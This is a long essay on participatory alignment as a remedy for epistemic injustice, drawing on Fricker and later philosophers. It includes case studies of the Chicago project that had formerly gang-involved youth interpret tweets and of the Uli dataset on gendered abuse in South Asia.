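# Participatory and community-authored inputs to AI alignment as remedies for epistemic injustice

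## Epistemic injustice and the points where values enter an AI system

Alignment means making an AI system behave in line with chosen values or norms. Participatory alignment means asking members of the public, or of a particular community, to help write the material that shapes the system's behaviour, such as a definition of online abuse, judgements about which of two chatbot answers is better, or a list of principles. One philosophical argument for this practice is that people who live with a certain kind of harm often have concepts for it that software developers lack. A system without those concepts will misread what these people say and what others say to them, and according to this argument the misreading is an injustice as well as a technical error.

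Epistemic injustice is a wrong that someone suffers as a knower, as when others disbelieve them or cannot understand them because of their social position. Miranda Fricker brought the term into mainstream analytic philosophy with a 2007 book of that name. Black feminist scholars had already worked on similar ideas, and *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) relays the criticism that Fricker gave them too little credit, though it still builds on Fricker's framework.

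Testimonial injustice, in that framework, means giving a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who they are. Kay and colleagues take their example from Flint, Michigan. After the city switched its water supply to the polluted Flint River, residents reported discoloured tap water that smelled of sewage. They could describe the problem clearly, but the authorities repeatedly dismissed them, and the crisis gained national attention only after academic researchers found alarming levels of lead. *Against hermeneutical gatekeeping* (Clanchy, 2026) summarizes the philosopher Michael Doan's explanation. A Michigan law put financially distressed cities under emergency managers, which in effect treated distress as a sign that residents could not govern themselves, and the managers therefore gave residents' reports little weight. Such prejudice need not be conscious. *Epistemic Injustice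 and The Preservation of Ignorance* (Fricker, 2016) notes that it can operate despite the hearer's sincere beliefs, and that the hearer also loses by staying ignorant of what the speaker knew.

Hermeneutical injustice is a person's inability to understand or communicate an important experience because their group had too little part in making shared concepts. Fricker's best-known example is Carmita Wood, whose story Clanchy retells from a memoir by Susan Brownmiller. In 1974 Wood was an administrative assistant in the physics department at Cornell University, where a professor would not stop touching her. She resigned and applied for unemployment benefits. When an official of the New York Department of Labor asked why she had left, Wood could say only that her reasons were "personal", and he rejected the claim. She then went to a feminist discussion group run by a former colleague, Lin Farley,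 where the women came up with the term "sexual harassment", too late for Wood to get the benefits.

Wood could have told the official in that interview that the professor flirted excessively or made her uncomfortable. Clanchy, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Rachel Fraser, explains why this would probably have failed: a concept fits its purpose only if the hearer will draw the right inferences from it. An official in 1974 was unlikely to conclude from "he flirted excessively" that the professor had seriously wronged her, though he might well have concluded it from "he sexually harassed me".

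### Missing concepts and refused concepts

Neither Wood nor the official had the concept. Fricker calls this the "maximal" case, but many cases are different. Her 2016 paper gives the example of Caribbean immigrants in post-war Britain. White Britons saw the question as whether to accept or reject the newcomers. Mike and Trevor Phillips, children of those immigrants, recall that their community never believed acceptance was Britain's to give or withhold, because they were already citizens. Their community could use the idea of a black British citizen among themselves, but it failed when they spoke to white Britons, who had not taken it up.

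Around 2012 several philosophers argued that such cases need their own theory, because the hearer may be refusing the concept. In *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice*, Pohlhaus (2012) coined the term "wilful hermeneutical ignorance" for a dominant group's refusal to take up concepts that a marginalized group already has and offers. Pohlhaus developed the idea by rereading one of Fricker's examples, the trial of Tom Robinson in *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury convicts an innocent black man.

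In the same year, Kristie Dotson gave the speaker's injury the name "contributory injustice." As Clanchy reconstructs it, the speaker understands her own experience because her community has the concepts for it, but she cannot get it across because this hearer refuses to learn those concepts or to use them as she does. One of Clanchy's illustrations comes from Ezgi Sertler's work on asylum in the United States. Immigration judges there tend to recognize female genital mutilation as persecution of women, but tend not to recognize domestic violence that way. Sertler's explanation is that female genital mutilation is rare in the United States, so condemning it affirms the country's moral superiority, while domestic violence is common. The motive is Sertler's inference, and a refusal can look much like incomprehension from the outside.

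Medina (2013), in *Imposed Silences and Shared Hermeneutical Responsibilities*, challenges an assumption in Fricker's 2007 definition, which located the gap in "the collective hermeneutical resource". Hermeneutical resources are the words, concepts and ways of interpreting that people use to make sense of experience, and Medina doubts that a divided society has a single stock of them. Gay people could signal their oppression to one another long before anyone coined "homophobia", and women with violent husbands were expressing their situation, in fragments, before the phrase "marital rape" existed. Medina also distinguishes hearers who simply fail to understand from those who replace the speaker's interpretation with a rival one, for example by hearing a complaint of harassment as an overreaction to harmless flirting. Davis (2018), in *On Epistemic Appropriation*, describes the same problem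 in terms of how concepts circulate. They form inside communities and reach other communities late, if at all, and the epistemically marginalized groups are those whose concepts are systematically least likely to spread.

In reply, Fricker concedes the importance of "midway" cases, where a community has the concept and outsiders do not, and points out that Wood's own story became one. Within a couple of years, feminists were readily naming sexual harassment while employers had yet to learn the term or were resisting it. The remaining disagreement is about blame. Fricker treats hermeneutical injustice as structural, with no individual perpetrator, and holds that the uncomprehending hearer is normally not at fault unless she could have known better, whereas in contributory injustice the hearer's refusal causes the harm.

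The right remedy depends on whether the community already has a concept for its experience. If nobody has the concept yet, people need time together to form it. Farley's group had to meet and compare experiences before there was anything to name, and Medina describes the same process as repeated attempts to communicate, starting with oneself and the people nearby. A questionnaire is a poor tool for this because whoever writes it must already know what to ask. If the community has the concept, another round of workshops only makes people explain themselves again. *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2026) lists epistemic exploitation, the systematic overburdening of marginalized people with such work, as a separate wrong. These people need uptake, which means that someone with power over the outcome adopts the concept and acts on it. Most communities will have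 some concepts at each stage, so a single project may need to provide for both.

### How guidelines, preference labels and constitutions shape a model

An annotation guideline gives people written instructions for labelling examples used to train or test a model. Suppose a guideline defines harassment and gives some examples. Annotators use it to label thousands of posts, and a classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, learns to reproduce their labels. The guideline's author decides which categories the classifier learns. If the guideline has no category for a certain kind of threat, careful labelling will not add one. A community could write the definitions and the borderline cases, and its members could also do the labelling.

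Preference labels serve to train chatbots. An annotator sees two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. In the usual formulation the reward model gives each response a score *r*, and the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each the same chance of being preferred. If one scores much higher, it is almost certain to be preferred. The formula does not include the annotators' reasons for their preferences. Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback.

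A community could supply the annotators here or write the instructions they follow, and the instructions probably matter more. Peter and Devlin (2025), in *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, review research on annotation work, much of which companies outsource to marginalized people under heavy workloads and strict quality checks. These annotators tend to put what they think the client wants ahead of their own views, so hiring a diverse workforce does not by itself produce diverse labels. Peter and Devlin also note that Ouyang and colleagues, in a 2022 OpenAI paper on the method, described aligning their model to "a specific human reference group" and acknowledged that it embodied their own preferences and those of their labellers.

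A constitution is a plain-language list of principles that developers use to train or steer a language model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model uses the principles to criticize and rewrite its own answers, and then to judge pairs of answers, which replaces part of the human annotators' work. A community can write a constitution without labelling any examples, so the constitution is probably the easiest of these inputs for a company to hand over.

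Writing the principles may be the easiest part to hand over to a community without giving up much control, because principles leave so much open. Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, draws on a study by Buyl and colleagues that sorted preference data by whether the relevant principles all favoured the same response, conflicted, or were not decisive. Conflict and indifference made up a large portion of the data. In those cases the annotator, human or machine, has to decide, and a better-or-worse label doesn't record how. Buyl and colleagues also found that annotators disagreed even where the principles should have settled the matter, and that the practical ranking of principles varied between datasets. A community could therefore write every line of a constitution and still have little influence over the hard cases if somebody else writes the tie-breaking rules.

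### From epistemic injustice to participation

Kay and colleagues, who all held positions at Google or Google DeepMind, connect this machinery to Fricker's theory of epistemic injustice.

1. Every society has a stock of shared concepts, and it bears the imprint of dominant groups. It covers the experiences of marginalized groups thinly or wrongly.
2. Generative models learn from material with the same distortions, and they lack the bodily and cultural experience that might correct them. Kay and colleagues call the result generative hermeneutical ignorance. Their example is a set of pictures from the image generator Midjourney in which Japanese feudal warriors, and Aztecs next to Spanish conquistadors, beam at the camera like modern Americans.
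3. Developers then train the model toward an ideal of the good assistant. If dominant groups alone write the rules for this, the risk of hermeneutical injustice is high, because the supposedly neutral viewpoint that they impose is their own.
4. Developers who engage meaningfully with affected groups can acquire the concepts they are missing. Epistemic justice is therefore a moral reason for participatory development.
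5. Some developers will not take up what they hear. Participation "may not be effective or even possible" in the face of wilful hermeneutical ignorance, and more radical systemic change is necessary.

The case for building a community's own concepts into an AI system is strongest when people must make themselves understood to get something they need. Often someone controls a benefit, a visa or a medical treatment and will release it only once people have explained themselves, an arrangement Clanchy calls hermeneutical gatekeeping. An automated system that screens reports of abuse has the same role as the official at the Department of Labor, because the user gets help only if the system classes what happened to her as abuse. The smiling warriors are a weaker example. The pictures may make everyone's sense of other cultures cruder, but they don't keep any particular person from getting something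 they need.

The evidence that engagement works is also thin. Kay and colleagues cite a study in which South Asian users examined how text-to-image models erased and misread their cultures. The study shows that users can find these faults, but not whether anyone fixed them, and according to the paper, the AI industry had not adopted participatory methods to any meaningful extent. A deeper difficulty is that the remedy relies on the goodwill of the people whose ignorance made it necessary. Kay and colleagues themselves expect AI makers to be slow to correct such misreadings, even when shown the evidence.

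Clanchy is even more pessimistic about hearers who refuse to understand. Clanchy argues that coining new terms, educating people, and bringing marginalized people into law, politics and journalism do not help against such hearers, because some people could still deliberately ignore a group's concepts even if its members held prominent positions in all of these professions. Clanchy proposes removing the need to be understood. With a generous enough universal basic income, Wood would not have had to explain anything to the official. Where those in power will not agree to such a change, people can sometimes go around the gatekeeper, as trans people do when they obtain hormones without a prescription. The equivalents for AI might be a platform that gives every user strong filtering tools without asking for proof of abuse, or a community that runs its own system. Clanchy grants that some gatekeeping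 is unavoidable, since a court has to understand what happened before it can punish harassment, and that it arguably does less harm when the gatekeeper belongs to the same group as the people seeking access.

Clanchy is answering a challenge from David Ludwig, who fears that work on epistemic justice draws attention away from material justice. Part of the worry is that recognition requires a powerful party to give up less than any other concession would. This applies almost unchanged to AI companies, which give up far less by publishing community-written principles than by sharing revenue or control.

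Peter and Devlin reach a related conclusion from Michel Foucault's argument that power and knowledge sustain each other. They see alignment as the way a few companies decide which of the many views in the training data a model will reproduce. Collecting input from under-represented groups for one general-purpose model leaves that decision with those companies. Peter and Devlin judge the participatory alignment projects they review to be consultative, and repeat a warning about "participation-washing", a show of inclusion without influence. They prefer alignment for specific uses that involves the people concerned and allows contradictory views. For a community with a concept of its own, this looks more promising than being included in a worldwide average, though Peter and Devlin accept that no alignment method can substitute for wider social change.

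Other recent work identifies more people who might be at fault and more kinds of harm. *Moving Towards Epistemic Autonomy* (2025) argues that academic researchers commit an injustice when they fail to consider, validate and empower the hermeneutical resources of the community they study. Researchers who run a participatory project are therefore also hearers, and can refuse to take up what participants offer. *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP* (2026) examines another author's proposed concept of "generative hermeneutical erasure", in which AI output erodes ways of making sense of the world that a community used to trust. The evidence is mainly that language models' answers to questions such as "What drives a person?" favor a supposed view from nowhere over non-Western ways of knowing. If that is right, a community can lose a concept it once had, and neither discussion groups nor uptake by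 outsiders would be quite the right response. The paper notes that it is still unclear what alternative systems should look like.

### Four questions for comparing projects

These arguments suggest four questions for comparing projects that otherwise have little in common, though no single author poses them together: whose concepts went into the system, whether those concepts survived conversion into labels or rules, whether the system acts on them, and who can revise or withdraw them.

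Kay and colleagues recommend engaging a diverse and representative sample of the population, but the argument from hermeneutical injustice favours the people who have the missing concept, and they may be few. If they make up one per cent of a country, a representative sample of a thousand will include about ten of them. It also matters which members of a community write its contribution because, as Medina insists, even small publics contain differences and dissent.

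Fraser's point about inference gives a test for converting community input into rules. A rule can keep a community's term but lose the conclusions the community would draw from it. In Clanchy's example, a jury has the concept of rape, but a juror infers from "she did not physically resist" that no rape took place. Annotators and models can likewise use the terms in a guideline but draw different conclusions from them than the community would.

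Razeghi shows how easily tests of whether the system acts on the concepts can go wrong. Many alignment tests use fixed pairs of responses collected in advance, but a deployed model produces its own responses, with its own probabilities. Razeghi bounds the gap between the failure rates in these two settings using the total variation distance between their response distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any one set of responses. When this distance is large, a good score on a community-approved dataset is weak evidence about the deployed system.

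The question of who can revise or withdraw comes from Medina's distinction between informants and inquirers. An informant answers the questions that others ask. An inquirer also asks questions, forms hypotheses and assesses what others claim to know. A project that treats someone only as an informant includes them in only part of the conversation, and Medina thinks fairness requires that the roles be reversible in principle. An annotator who applies a finished guideline is an informant, but being able to send the guideline back would give them part of the inquirer's role.

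Being able to withdraw a concept matters because sharing it is not always in a community's interest. Fricker cites the writer Alice Walker, who grew up under segregation in the American South. Walker's parents taught their children to see white people as "very stunted" and to treat their conduct like the weather. That understanding gave the family strength, and they had little to gain from explaining it to white neighbours. A community today may have equally good reasons to keep a concept out of an AI system, or to withdraw it after seeing how the system uses it.

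## Chicago: formerly gang-involved young people interpret tweets

Gakirah Barnes joined a Chicago gang at 13, posted more than 27,000 tweets, and died in a shooting in April 2014, aged 17. Desmond Patton, a social work researcher then at Columbia University, worked with computer scientists there to study her tweets and those of the people she talked to. They wanted software that would pick out posts expressing aggression or loss, so violence outreach workers could step in before grief turned into retaliation. The computer scientists often misread the posts, so the project hired young people from Chicago neighbourhoods with high rates of violence to explain them.

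The posts mix African American Vernacular English with gang slang, emojis, abbreviations and local names. Blevins, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2016) found in *Automatically Processing Tweets from Gang-Involved Youth* that Wiktionary had entries for only about half of the nonstandard words, and that fewer than half of those entries gave the right meaning.

One post contains the phrases "aint kill yo mans" and "ion kno ya homie" (I don't know your friend). An outsider would probably think the author was denying involvement in a real killing, and might label the post as aggression. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018) report in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion* that the project's young advisers recognized the words as lyrics by the Chicago rapper Lil Durk. Unless something else in the post pointed to a conflict, its author was just quoting a song.

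Outsiders also make the opposite mistake of overlooking an insult. The advisers explained that "Jay Smokin", which looks like a remark about marijuana, insults a dead rival by naming marijuana after him. The tweet's author had allegedly killed Jay. The same tweet mourns "DMoney", a friend shot dead by Chicago police. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (Chang, Zhong and colleagues, 2018) includes another tweet, in which someone boasts of "smokin on" DMoney, and the annotators labelled it aggression. Readers need to know whose friend DMoney was to tell whether these tweets mourn him or insult him.

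### Who wrote the categories

In the first round, two 18-year-old African American men went through 718 tweets in a spreadsheet, noting their first impressions, the tone, the emotion and the meaning of the language. A social work professor and two master's students learned the language from these notes. *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (Patton, McKeown and colleagues, 2016) reports that the team then drew up a codebook from a random sample of 50 tweets, with 26 categories including threats, grief, money and relationships. The young men phoned in to the team's meetings about the codes and explained unfamiliar expressions.

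Frey and colleagues later described a larger role for the young men, writing that the 26 themes came from the young men's interpretations together with thematic analysis. The two accounts are compatible if the young men explained what the tweets meant and the social workers named and grouped those meanings. The young men could object at the meetings, but none of the papers mentions a category they proposed or rejected.

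The team then merged the 26 categories into three: aggression, loss and other. Aggression covered insults, threats and bragging, but also hypervigilance and challenges to authority. In one tweet, the writer warns that anybody could be shot in this life, so don't get caught without a gun. The writer could have been frightened, and the tweet seems to fit hypervigilance, which the scheme counts as aggression. *Detecting and Reducing Bias in a High Stakes Domain* (Zhong, Chen et al., 2019) discusses a post that curses the state and the police and ends with a sad face. It met the definitions of both aggression and loss. The annotators chose loss, partly because police had recently arrested someone close to the writer, but a single label could not record both.

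The routine that Frey and colleagues describe involved two men, one Black and one Latino, who had left gangs and were apparently a different pair from the first. The director of a violence prevention organization picked them, and Columbia formally hired them. Frey and colleagues thank them in the paper but don't name them. At first the two men left vital information out of their interpretations because they assumed everybody knew it. The researchers had them annotate alongside people who didn't know the neighbourhoods, until the men saw how much outsiders missed.

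The two men then interpreted 185 tweets, which became training material for social work students. Two students labelled each later tweet, and when they disagreed, one of the young men or a specialist from the lab chose the more accurate label. This check missed any mistake that both students made, although the young men also kept coding a random sample, which may have caught some of these errors. In Medina's terms, the young men were mostly informants, because they could correct how others applied the categories but had much less say over what the categories were.

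The young men probably had less influence on the part-of-speech tagger, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on to give the classifier clues. Frey and colleagues say that the young men's readings informed it. But according to Blevins and colleagues, the annotators who labeled the words by hand often did not know the language. They disagreed over whether "stony spot" was an ordinary phrase or the name of a place, which someone from the area could presumably have told them. The tagger scored 89.8% on the tweets used to develop it, against 81.5% for an existing Twitter tagger. Frey and colleagues quote only this comparison, but on a separate test set the lead was smaller, at 81.5% against 78.0%.

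### Local experts saw more aggression than students did

The project also compared the two kinds of annotator directly. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues had two African American experts from Chicago and two social work students label the same 1,851 tweets with images. One expert was a community member in his early twenties, and the other was an outreach worker in her late twenties. The paper describes neither as formerly gang-involved. In the table, a correlation of 1 would mean that two annotators, or the two groups, applied a label to exactly the same tweets.

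| Label | Students, combined | Experts, combined | Correlation between students | Correlation between experts | Correlation between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggression | 6.7% | 23.6% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.38 |
| Loss | 18.0% | 19.9% | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Substance use | 12.6% | 15.5% | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The groups largely agreed about loss and substance use, but the experts found aggression three and a half times as often as the students. In about 95% of the disagreements over aggression, the experts saw it and the students didn't. This conflicts with the expectation that community annotators will mainly clear innocent posts, as with the Lil Durk lyric.

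Hand gestures explain part of the gap. The experts distinguished "throwing up" a gang's sign, which shows affiliation, from "throwing down" the sign, which shows disrespect. Gestures had no significant effect on the students' aggression labels, so hiring more students would not have exposed the problem. The experts also recognized a handmade card as one sent from prison, and the faces in a drawing as local rappers who had been killed. The bias was sometimes reversed for substance use. When the groups disagreed about a picture with a joint in it, the students were nearly always the ones who had applied the substance use label.

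Patton and colleagues suggest that a missed threat could lead to the death of someone the experts know, while the students may have been wary of stereotyping Black youth. Some of the gap may also come from different definitions of aggression rather than local knowledge. To learn how the experts defined aggression, the researchers gave them no definition, whereas the students had weeks of training. The experts also worked fast, usually returning the data within 48 hours, and admitted to some mistakes. With two people in each group, one person's habits can strongly affect the results.

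The project came closest to letting community members say what a category meant when it withheld the definition, though the three labels were already fixed and the members' answer did not necessarily prevail. *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention* (Blandfort, Patton and colleagues, 2018) reports that at least one annotator saw aggression in 457 of the same tweets, but a majority did in only 185. The researchers added a fifth vote only where the students disagreed with each other, so a post that both experts but neither student called aggressive stayed tied at two votes to two, without a majority.

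### What the classifiers learned

The project's models date from 2016 to 2019 and are now history. Their scores use the F1 measure, which combines precision, the share of flagged posts that annotators had given the label, with recall, the share of labelled posts that the system flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best realistic system in the 2016 paper scored 62 out of 100 for aggression and 64 for loss, on a test set of only 102 tweets. It caught 92% of the aggressive posts, but more than half of its aggression flags were wrong. Blevins and colleagues argued that this trade-off was acceptable because an outreach worker would check each flag. It would be much harder to defend if the flags went to someone who could make arrests.

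Chang and colleagues enlarged the labelled set to 4,936 tweets and tried to give the model some of the context that human readers use. They added a numerical summary of the author's posts over the previous 90 days, a score for aggression and loss in the author's posts from the previous two days, and a summary of past exchanges with anyone the tweet mentioned. F1 rose from 38.2 to 42.0 for aggression and from 74.3 to 75.9 for loss. These scores cannot be compared with those from 2016 because the data were different. When the researchers retrained the 2016 system on the new tweets, it scored only 33.7 for aggression.

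The improvement was modest, and a history of posts is a poor substitute for knowing the people who wrote them. The model could not recognize a hashtag calling for a jailed friend's release as an expression of loss, because it treated the whole hashtag as one unknown word.

The same study also compared word embeddings, which are numerical representations of words learned from the words around them. Embeddings from this social network gave an average F1 of 67.2, compared with 61.2 for those from a general collection of African American English and 62.5 for those from tweets posted in the gangs' own part of the South Side. The latter two did slightly worse than starting from random numbers. A representative sample of Black Americans, or even of people posting from the same streets, would probably have missed much of this network's language.

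The context model scored better, but it sometimes relied on words that have little to do with aggression. Zhong and colleagues removed words from tweets one at a time to see which ones most influenced the model. In at least a tenth of its aggression predictions, words such as "a" and "on" were among the two most influential. The team then asked domain experts to highlight the words that made a post aggressive, and trained a new model to attend to them. The paper does not say that these experts came from the neighbourhood. In 69% of cases, the new model's most influential word was one the experts had highlighted, up from 54% for the earlier model, while F1 for aggression rose by less than two points. The experts also contested 39 of the 329 existing aggression labels, but the team kept the existing labels in its tests for comparability.

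### Better interpretation can also help the police

Police were already reading such posts. Frey and colleagues cite a 2015 police chiefs' survey in which about 95% of agencies used social media in some way. Patton and colleagues write that more than 100 young Black men in New York, some of whom had no part in the crime, were arrested because of misread gestures on Facebook.

Ordinary software is unlikely to read the posts more fairly. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested emotion detectors on tweets from Los Angeles, using labels from African American speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). One popular model wrongly found anger in 25% of the non-angry tweets in general American English and in 60% of those in AAVE. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) gave 19 models the same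 messages in both varieties. All 19 judged the AAVE version angry more often, though the difference was statistically significant for only nine, and 18 judged it toxic more often. So keeping a community's language out of AI systems does not protect its members from being misread.

Reading their tweets accurately can also hurt them. Recognizing the Lil Durk lyric clears the person who posted it, but explaining "Jay Smokin" could give a detective a suspect in a killing. The young men also decoded a tweet about the pointlessness of informing on others after an arrest, and its author would hardly have wanted outsiders to have a guide to local slang. The stakes are higher than in Alice Walker's example, because the people in this dataset could go to prison.

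The researchers recognized the danger and took precautions. Frey and colleagues chose to share data and methods with community violence prevention groups but not with the police, and required a signed agreement from anyone seeking the data. They altered the tweets they published so nobody could find them by searching. Blandfort and colleagues withheld the raw tweets. SAFELab, Patton's research group, says it removes accounts that have gone private and convenes an advisory board that includes formerly gang-involved youth.

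These safeguards came late and have gaps. In 2016 Blevins and colleagues posted their dataset publicly, and Patton, McKeown and colleagues planned to offer their tools to "government and community organizations". Under its rules, SAFELab does not "currently" share data with law enforcement. Frey and colleagues argue that community groups depend on people trusting that contact with them will not lead to police intervention, but in the same year Chang and colleagues leave it to those groups to decide "if and when to involve law enforcement". The US military research agency DARPA partly funded Chang and colleagues' study, and the study's code is public. Even with rules against data sharing, a police department could hire its own local informants and copy the published method.

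The young people who wrote the tweets had the least control. Blandfort and colleagues asked for their consent and got no replies, and SAFELab calls individual consent "unreasonable to expect" from such a hard-to-reach group. Those who know the dataset exists can get out of it by making their accounts private. The papers describe no way for the hired experts to withdraw an interpretation once it had shaped the labels.

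A different purpose might lower the risk. *A human-machine partnered approach for identifying social media signals* (Stuart, Riley and Pourreza, 2020) looked for traumatic grief in tweets from 18 Chicago gang territories to improve trauma services. But grief can also be treated as a warning sign, because Patton's group found that posts about loss tend to precede aggressive ones. An outside review, *Artificial Intelligence, Big Data, and mHealth*, presents the lab's work as a possible way to detect violent intent early.

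None of the Chicago papers reports outreach workers using the finished tool. The lab moved to the University of Pennsylvania in 2022, and its recent work uses other material. *Centering joy in AI development and implementation* (Moser, 2025) describes a study that recruited 125 New York students and Black residents of Harlem, who wrote 949 posts about their emotions on a research platform. Unlike the Chicago Twitter users, they had agreed to take part. Joy was the most striking theme, even among people describing loss, and the group now plans to test a joy-centred design framework on JoyNet, a new platform for young people.

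## Uli: activists in South Asia define gendered abuse

Uli is a free browser plugin that hides abusive words and posts on Twitter (now X) from the person who installs it. It can also archive abusive posts for people who want to file a complaint. The name is Tamil for chisel. Two Indian organizations built it: the Centre for Internet and Society (CIS), which researches technology and policy, and Tattle Civic Tech, which makes datasets and tools to counter online harm. They began work in June 2021 with a grant from Omidyar Network India and launched the plugin in July 2022.

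The plugin needed a classifier trained on labelled tweets in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. CIS and Tattle asked people who had faced or fought gendered abuse what should count as abuse, then paid some of them to label the tweets. These activists had more say over the categories than the young men in Chicago did.

### From interviews to a guideline

In *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) describe interviews and focus groups with more than thirty activists and researchers who work on gender and minority rights in South Asia. Participants stressed context: who wrote a post, whom it addressed, and what was in the news. They reported that much of the abuse came as images and videos. Some argued that Indian English, which mixes in words from other languages, needed separate treatment, and the team agreed.

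Some of the conversations went badly. Cheshta Arora, a social scientist who worked on the team, recalls in *…the tool is under development…* (2023) an online workshop where participants fell silent when the team tried to collect slurs from them. The participants objected that images did more harm than text, and that only an urban, English-speaking elite used Twitter. One feminist technologist advised the team not to worry much about detecting abuse automatically, and to build simple filters, archiving tools and easier ways to complain. A team member replied that machine learning was a priority because Indian languages lacked such tools and the team had promised it to the funders.

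In *To think of interdisciplinarity as intercurrence* (2023), Cheshta Arora and Tattle's co-founder Tarunima Prabhakar later conceded that the question of whether to build a machine-learning tool at all "ended up being foreclosed from the start". The activists could influence the definition of abuse, but the funded plan was already to use that definition to build such a tool.

Four researchers on the team, all of marginalized genders, turned the interviews and earlier literature into a guideline. For three months they labelled small batches of tweets and compared their answers. At first they labelled themes such as transphobia and body shaming, kinds of abuse such as sarcasm and threats, and whether the abuse was explicit or implicit. The activists who would do the labelling had other jobs, so the researchers then reduced these categories to two questions: is the post gendered abuse, and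 does it contain explicit or aggressive language? When agreement among the four passed 0.3, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they opened the task to outside activists.

### Why one question became two

The outside annotators practised in pairs, with each pair completing two or three rounds of labelling a hundred posts and discussing their disagreements. Some disagreements came from misreading the guideline. Others arose because the team had replaced every username with a placeholder, so the annotators couldn't see whom a post addressed and each imagined a recipient. The interview participants had named the recipient as one of the things that mattered most.

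*Making of Uli* (2022), a newsletter by CIS and Tattle, gives the example of a tweet with no gendered words. It tells someone that their own "quom" (community) isn't afraid of them, and to look at what is happening in Afghanistan. An annotator who imagines a Muslim woman journalist reading it might well call it gendered abuse, while one who imagines two men arguing probably won't. On a single yes-or-no question, their answers would look like a disagreement about what abuse is, although they might agree completely if they knew who the recipient was.

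The team therefore split the question in two, which gave three in all:

1. Is the post gendered abuse if it is not directed at a person of marginalized gender or sexuality?
2. Is it gendered abuse if it is directed at such a person?
3. Is it explicit or aggressive?

The undirected question covers outright misogyny, such as claims that women are unfit for professional life. The directed question is much broader, because the annotators considered any hate speech aimed at a person of marginalized gender to be gendered abuse, even if it attacked their caste or religion. In datasets that treat gender as one ground of hatred among many, the Afghanistan tweet would probably be labeled as religious hate, if it were labeled as hate at all.

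Arora and colleagues say the annotators' practice rounds led to the split, which would mean that the annotators helped shape the guideline as well as apply it. But the newsletter listed a version of the directed question in January 2022, two months before the main labelling began, and presented it as the result of the team's own "head-breaking", so it is hard to tell how much of the idea came from the annotators. Tattle's *Context Matters* (2024) gives another reason for the undirected question: some tweets insulted a man with derogatory language about women's anatomy.

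Annotators often used the distinction. For 6,058 posts, about a quarter of the dataset, at least one annotator gave different answers to the first two questions. The English annotators judged 1,384 times that a post was abusive only if directed, and 74 times that it was abusive only if undirected.

People who later used the data had trouble telling the questions apart. Even Arora and colleagues seem to have swapped the explanations of the first two in their final list, although the English annotators' answers fit the order given here. Tattle then ran a public contest to build classifiers from the data, using only label 1 and the label for explicit language. This left out label 2, and with it half of the distinction. The organizers' report, *Overview of the 2023 ICON Shared Task on Gendered Abuse Detection* (Vaidya, Joshi and colleagues, 2024), defines label 1 as the directed question. The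 winning team's paper, *"Breaking the Silence" Detecting and Mitigating Gendered Abuse* (Vetagiri, Kalita and colleagues, 2024), describes it as covering abuse of people who are *not* from marginalized groups.

The plugin's design was a bigger problem because, according to the newsletter, the tool would remove only posts labeled yes on all three questions. The Afghanistan tweet contains no explicit language, so it would probably have stayed on the screen. If the released plugin followed that plan, the activists' broader idea of abuse shaped the labels but had little effect on what users saw.

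### What the three questions left out

None of the questions is about caste or religion. An annotator could mark a casteist insult as gendered abuse, but her answer would not record that caste was the reason. Anyone checking whether a classifier misses abuse of Dalit women (Dalits are the people whom the caste system once treated as "untouchable") would first have to find the relevant tweets. There are also no questions about sarcasm or threats, although both had their own categories in the early trials and the workshop participants had singled out humour, sarcasm and stereotyping as important forms of abuse.

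The dataset consists of single posts, so other kinds of abuse cannot appear in it. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that it covers only what is visible in the text, which excludes images, leaks of private information and repeated unwanted contact. The team told annotators not to mark "good morning" as creepy, though they could mark "you are cute" as abuse if it was directed at someone. The instruction made sense because a classifier that reads one post at a time would be useless if it flagged every "good morning". But a woman who gets that message every day from a stranger may have good reason to be afraid, and annotators following the guideline could not record that. The dataset also misses threats that depend on the sender's earlier behavior.

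### Sixteen annotators and their disagreements

Twenty annotators started and sixteen finished, six for Hindi and five each for English and Tamil. At least a third were Muslim or Dalit, and most lived in large cities. They worked from March to July 2022 and could stop whenever they liked. The team paid them per post, at a rate the paper doesn't give, and made all of them co-authors except one who asked to stay anonymous. In Chicago, by contrast, Frey and colleagues had thanked their young advisers without naming them.

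The work was still unpleasant, and one annotator congratulated the team on building "a perfect torture machine". The team expected annotators to label forty posts an hour, which left them a minute and a half to imagine each post in several settings.

To find the posts, the team collected 1.3 million tweets by searching for slurs the activists had supplied and by looking at accounts known for abuse and replies to prominent women. It then scored the tweets with existing hate-speech models and drew about half of the sample from the lower half of the scores, which gave the annotators a chance to find abuse the models had missed.

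The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which is

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance).

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

| Language | Posts | Abuse if undirected | Abuse if directed | Explicit or aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7,638 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Hindi | 7,714 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Tamil | 7,914 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.72 |

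These figures are low for content analysis, where researchers often look for 0.8. The directed question has the lowest agreement in every language, and in English it is below the 0.3 that the team had reached in its own trials. Annotators were told the recipient's gender but had to imagine everything else, including the sender, the sender's relationship to the recipient, and the recipient's caste and religion. Arora and colleagues don't report agreement for the original single question, so we can't tell whether splitting it helped.

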